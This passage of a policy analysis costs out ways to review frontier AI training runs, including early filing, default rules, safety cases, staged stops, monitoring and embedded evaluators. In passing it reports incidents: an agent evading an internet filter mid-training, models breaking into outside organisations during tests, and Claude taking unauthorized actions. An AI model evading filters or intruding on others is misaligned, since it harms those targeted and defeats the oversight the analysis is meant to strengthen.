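A fixed compute threshold also becomes less effective over time. At the same rate of algorithmic progress, in about two years a developer will be able to match today's 10^26-operation model with only 10^25 operations. Lowering the threshold to compensate would subject many more runs to review, most of them probably harmless.

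The newest frontier models will remain hard to hide as long as developers need the largest clusters to build them. Reviewers can therefore keep finding the first model to reach a new capability while missing later models that match it. CNAS estimated that developers without access to better hardware would reach a frontier capability only two to three years after the leading developers, provided that new algorithms stayed widely available. It concluded that limits on compute slow the spread of a capability but do not stop it, and work better alongside controls on the trained models.

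## How can a review be arranged so that less compute waits?

No compute sits idle if the review ends before the cluster is ready, so the cheapest change is to let developers apply early. Other arrangements shorten the review or make each day of waiting less expensive, but some make rubber-stamping more likely or give developers new ways to avoid review.

### Filing before the cluster is ready

If a developer files for a 60-day review 60 days before the cluster is ready, the delay d is zero, and both the idle cost and the lateness cost disappear.

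Developers could often file that early because, as Belfield notes, a lot of planning and internal checking precedes a frontier run. He suggests that governments first require notice of planned runs, then a structured case that each run is acceptably safe, and eventually approval. The case would describe the model's expected capabilities and risks and the developer's information security and testing plans. A developer can write most of the security and testing parts while it is still installing chips.

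Early filing also reduces pressure on the reviewer. While the cluster is unfinished, another week of questions costs the developer almost nothing. Nobody can accuse the agency of wasting $22 million a day unless the review continues after the cluster is ready. Developers also have less reason to avoid a review that doesn't delay them, although those that expect a refusal will still want to avoid it.

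The drawback is that the plan may change after filing. A strict law could make the developer train with exactly the recipe it filed. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, methods 90 days newer could finish a 90-day run in about 69 days, so freezing the recipe during a 90-day review could add up to 21 days to the run. Those 21 days would cost about $120 million on the standard H100 cluster at March's rent, and the model would arrive later. The actual loss would be smaller because developers settle much of a recipe weeks ahead anyway, but a freeze could easily cost more than a short wait. Reopening the review after every change would be no better, so the approval has to allow ordinary improvements.

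Developers might also file for runs they may never start, to hold a place in the queue. A small agency could spend months reviewing plans that nobody carries out, unless each application costs the developer something.

### What happens when the deadline passes?

A company that wants to test a new drug on people in the United States applies to the FDA and may start the trial after 30 days unless the agency objects. If the FDA objects, it issues a clinical hold, and the company has to wait until the FDA lifts it. *Investigational New Drug applications* (Lapteva and Pariser, 2016) reports that the FDA put about 9% of the applications it received in 2013 on hold, so a short deadline doesn't stop reviewers from objecting. The danger of letting a trial start without explicit approval is also limited, because a first trial usually involves fewer than 100 people and the FDA can halt it later.

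Mergers can also go ahead by default when the waiting period ends, but the agencies can extend the wait more easily. Companies usually wait 30 days after notifying the government. If an agency asks for more information in that time, the wait continues until 30 days after both companies have supplied it. The agencies ask for more in about 2% of reported deals, but those investigations often last around a year. Some buyers withdraw their notice and file again, which gives the agency another 30 days and may spare the buyers the longer investigation.

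An agency that lets a merger through can still sue afterwards, but a late challenge is hard to win. The Federal Trade Commission reviewed Facebook's purchase of Instagram in 2012, sued over it in 2020 and lost in 2025. A government could act much faster by ordering a developer to delete a model, but the order wouldn't recover copies that hackers had already stolen.

Rocket launches have the opposite default, so a rocket stays on the ground if the regulator misses its deadline. US law gives the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) 180 days from accepting an application to decide on a launch licence. The FAA can pause that period while it waits for missing information.

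In September 2024 SpaceX complained that its Starship rocket had been ready for a fifth test flight since early August, but that the FAA didn't expect to decide before late November. The FAA replied that SpaceX had changed the vehicle and the flight plan, which required more review. It approved the flight on 12 October, about ten weeks after the company said it was ready. The FAA had already licensed earlier Starship flights, so a change of plan can undo the benefit of an early approval.

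Also in September 2024, the FAA proposed $633,009 in fines against SpaceX for two launches in 2023 that went ahead with changes the agency hadn't approved. Renting the standard H100 cluster for three hours costs more than that, so a fine of that size wouldn't persuade an AI developer to wait.

If a run is approved by default unless the reviewer objects by a deadline, the developer can plan around that deadline. But an overworked reviewer may let some runs through unread or raise a weak objection to gain time. Suppose an agency has 30 days to review a run and extends one review in ten by another 90. A developer that files 30 days early has no delay unless its review is extended, in which case leaving an H100 cluster idle costs it $508 million. The average cost is about $51 million a run, but a small company might not survive an extended review.

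If refusal is the default, a run can't go ahead just because the reviewer ran out of time. But the agency can hold a run indefinitely without explaining why, and each extra day gives the developer more reason to press for approval or look for a way around the review.

Anthropic's draft federal bill strongly favours approval. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, as saying the aim is to let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards. An independent evaluator's assessment would support the request. Commerce would have to persuade a judge, whereas the FDA can impose a hold itself. If the review took place before training, Commerce would have to make its case without a model to test.

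A statute could also use both defaults. If the agency doesn't respond in time, a run that closely resembles ones it has already approved might be allowed to proceed, while a much larger run would still need an explicit decision. This would concentrate the long waits on the runs that most need scrutiny, but it would also give developers a reason to describe each run as similar to approved ones.

### Approving a safety case once

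A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear power plants already have to produce them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to decisions about developing AI, including training, as well as releasing it. An agency could review one full case for a developer's training programme, then review only how each new run differs from it. If the first review took 90 days and later ones took 14, d would fall for every run after the first.

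OpenAI published guidelines for this kind of documentation on 29 September 2026. According to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express, they cover alignment training, containment and monitoring during reinforcement learning. Developers would keep unalterable records of their agents' actions, and a live monitoring system could automatically pause a run before it caused harm. Mowshowitz adds in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the guidelines call for approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and for the ability to roll a model back to an earlier version.

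The guidelines leave out pretraining, the first stage that a review before training would delay. OpenAI also calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

Review before pretraining is difficult partly because no model exists yet. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Before pretraining, the developer can only forecast the system, so the case must rest mainly on the surroundings, such as the sandbox (a closed environment in which the model runs) and the network. These are a reasonable basis for judging the training itself. OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it relies more heavily on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less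 certain of a model's alignment. A reviewer could inspect much of this setup before the cluster is ready, which makes early filing easier.

The approval would need to list clearly which changes require a new review. For example, engineers might be free to improve the mix of training data but need a new decision before exceeding the approved compute by a tenth or giving the model internet access.

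Small changes can still add up to a large one that nobody examines. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX as a variant of a design from the 1960s. During development, Boeing gave the plane's flight-control software more power to push the nose down, and some FAA officials reviewing it didn't learn of the change. Two crashes later killed 346 people. An AI agency could reduce this risk by reviewing the whole case again every year and after any serious incident.

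Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's full list would be a big improvement on current practice, but not an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard blocked it. Lifland opposes using safety cases to pace AI and prefers caps on the compute that companies use for AI research. Given the state of risk assessment, he expects any government decision to block a run to involve contested judgment calls, but he would still rather give governments that power than trust the companies. If he is right, the first case could take far longer than 90 days, because the agency and the developer would first have to agree on what counts as safe enough.

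A common format might shorten that argument. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz. An agency that adopted that body's standards unchanged would let applicants set the criteria for their own review.

### Stopping points during the run

In a staged review, the agency at first approves only the first part of a run. The developer stops at set points, tests the partly trained model and continues if the results are acceptable. The first review can be shorter because less depends on it, and later reviews use measurements instead of forecasts. Approval by silence is also less risky if it covers only the training before the first stop.

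If the cluster sits idle during the stops, three stops of three days each would cost about $51 million on the H100 cluster at March's rent. The developer can avoid most of this by saving a copy of the model for the tests and continuing to train during the review. If the reviewer objects after three days, the developer throws away three days of training, worth $17 million. If reviewers object at one stop in ten, the average loss is $1.7 million a stop. But the agency has to be confident that three more days of training can do no harm.

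That is usually a fair assumption during pretraining, because the model predicts text and takes no actions. The main danger is probably theft of the weights, and a model that is 10% trained is worth much less to a thief than a finished one. In reinforcement learning, however, the model may act, sometimes with tools. The OpenAI agent that got around an internet filter in September did it in the middle of a training run, so a stop at the end of the run would have been too late to prevent it.

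Testing can also do harm. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several cases in 2026 in which models broke into outside organisations during tests. Anthropic identified three victims only after reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs. Google reported in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. A 90-day training run that began in May would have finished by the time Google reported this.

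The first stop should therefore come before the model gets tools or network access, even if the developer has used little compute by then. Between stops, safety depends on continuous monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary and staff can't rule out a real violation within another 30 minutes, they should pause the activity. A model could do a lot of damage in that hour, but waiting for the next formal stop might take weeks.

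OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the inference it covers. If a 30-day stage of reinforcement learning consisted entirely of monitored inference, the monitoring would cost the equivalent of six days' rent, or $34 million. The actual cost would be lower because some of the compute goes to updating the weights.

Some failures appear only when people start using a model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of one long-running model revealed failures that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and added monitoring before it restored limited use. It now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. If a law let regulators approve training and internal use together, there would be one fewer review, but regulators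 would lose the chance to act on the finished model's test results before internal use began.

Stopping a run late for review also puts more pressure on the agency. By the middle of a 90-day run, the developer has used $254 million of compute. This sunk cost shouldn't affect the decision, but it makes a refusal look wasteful. The agency can resist that pressure by publishing the passing scores before the run starts. It also needs a stop near the end of the run, or developers will save the work that raises capabilities most until after the last test.

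### Embedded evaluators and review fees

A reviewer who already knows the company can decide faster. Amodei wants the law to require embedded evaluators, outside experts with roughly the same access as employees, and writes that Anthropic has begun working with some. They could follow a training plan as it develops, so the plan wouldn't be new to the agency when the review began.

Embedded evaluators could also make evasion harder. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic will see the day pretraining starts. The company also decides for itself which safety research is exempt from its 14-day limit on using new models. An embedded evaluator could check both the start date and the exemptions.

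The usual objection is that people who work beside a company's staff every day come to share their outlook. Evaluators who need the company's permission to stay may also hesitate to offend it. METR's investigation at Anthropic gives some evidence each way. Anthropic redacted many of the findings, but Ajeya Cotra of METR still said publicly that the company seemed to have crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, a conclusion Anthropic itself had not reached (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

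The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants and moves them to another site after at most seven years. An AI agency could rotate its evaluators more often and leave the final decision to officials who work elsewhere. It could also require a company to show it any findings redacted from the public version.

Fees would lower d by paying for more reviewers. If 20 more specialists cost $20 million a year and the agency reviews ten runs a year, the fee is $2 million a run. The developer recovers that if the larger staff shortens its wait by nine hours. Drug companies already pay such fees, and Congress now lets builders pay for faster NEPA reviews.

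An agency funded by fees may start to treat applicants as customers, especially if it loses money when it is slow, as the FDA could. A safer fee would be the same whatever the agency decides and however long it takes. Charging developers when they file would also discourage applications for runs that may never happen.

### Other work, and the same wait for everyone

If some waiting remains, the law can let the developer use the chips for other work. This lowers w − a but does not change L(d). It also reduces what the developer gains from evasion, but makes it harder to detect a training run that starts early.

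The law would have to define which work must wait for review. In August 2026 OpenAI held its largest reinforcement learning run while smaller-scale training and evaluations continued. After the Hugging Face incident, it had also paused models in its research clusters that could run code or reach the internet, and then cleared that work one job at a time. It gave safety and alignment work priority in the move to more secure systems. Holding one named run is simpler, because a government that had to clear every job would need a large staff. It also avoids arguments about whether an experiment counts as safety research.

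Running smaller experiments during a review can also reduce L(d) a little. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei acknowledges such experiments are continuing during Anthropic's six-week delay and will make up for some of it. A government would have reason to object only if it wanted to slow AI progress as well as examine the run, and reviewing single runs is a poor way to slow it.

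How a hold ends affects how the chips can be used in the meantime. When Anthropic paused some training in the summer, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and gave pretraining researchers safeguard and security tasks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before it could return. Such criteria are a better reason to end a hold than a fixed date, but a developer that doesn't know when it will meet them can't promise the chips to anyone else.

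Applying the same wait to all developers lowers L(d), because rivals gain no time to catch up. The agency could make every developer wait the full period, even when it finishes a review early. Developers would then gain nothing by pressing reviewers to hurry, but their compute would sit idle for no safety benefit unless they filed far enough ahead. Companies that agree on a common wait among themselves risk violating antitrust law, but Mowshowitz notes that an agreement made in response to a law avoids this problem.

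Foreign developers would still be exempt, but they may gain less from this than it seems. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. Delaying American training also delays what they can copy, so a day of review probably shortens American companies' lead by less than a day. ChinaTalk still expects direct limits on American developers to shorten that lead somewhat.

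### A schedule for the standard cluster

If a run on 100,000 H100s needs a 90-day review and the developer files 75 days before the cluster is ready, the chips wait for the last 15 days of the review. The table compares this with what happens if the schedule slips, using March's rent of $5.6 million a day and assuming the chips do no other work.

| Case | Days the cluster waits | Idle cost |
|---|---|---|
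| Developer files 75 days early | 15 | $85 million |
| Same, but the cluster is 15 days late | 0 | none |
| Same, but a change of plan adds 30 days to the review | 45 | $254 million |
| Developer files when the cluster is ready | 90 | $508 million |

At the later rent of $6.6 million a day, the 15-day wait would cost $99 million. At March's rent it would cost $85 million, or $49 million if the developer redeploys the chips, loses seven days to switching and earns 80% of the rent on the other eight.

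The model is also 15 days late, which at $18.5 million a day adds $277 million, for a total of $362 million if the chips sit idle. If the developer had filed when the cluster was ready and its rivals hadn't had to wait, it would have lost its whole seven-week lead, worth $905 million, and the total would have been $1.4 billion.

Filing another 15 days earlier would remove the wait, if the plan is ready by then. But an earlier plan is more likely to need a change that adds 30 days to the review. Filing earlier still shortens the average wait unless it raises the chance of such a change by 50 percentage points or more.
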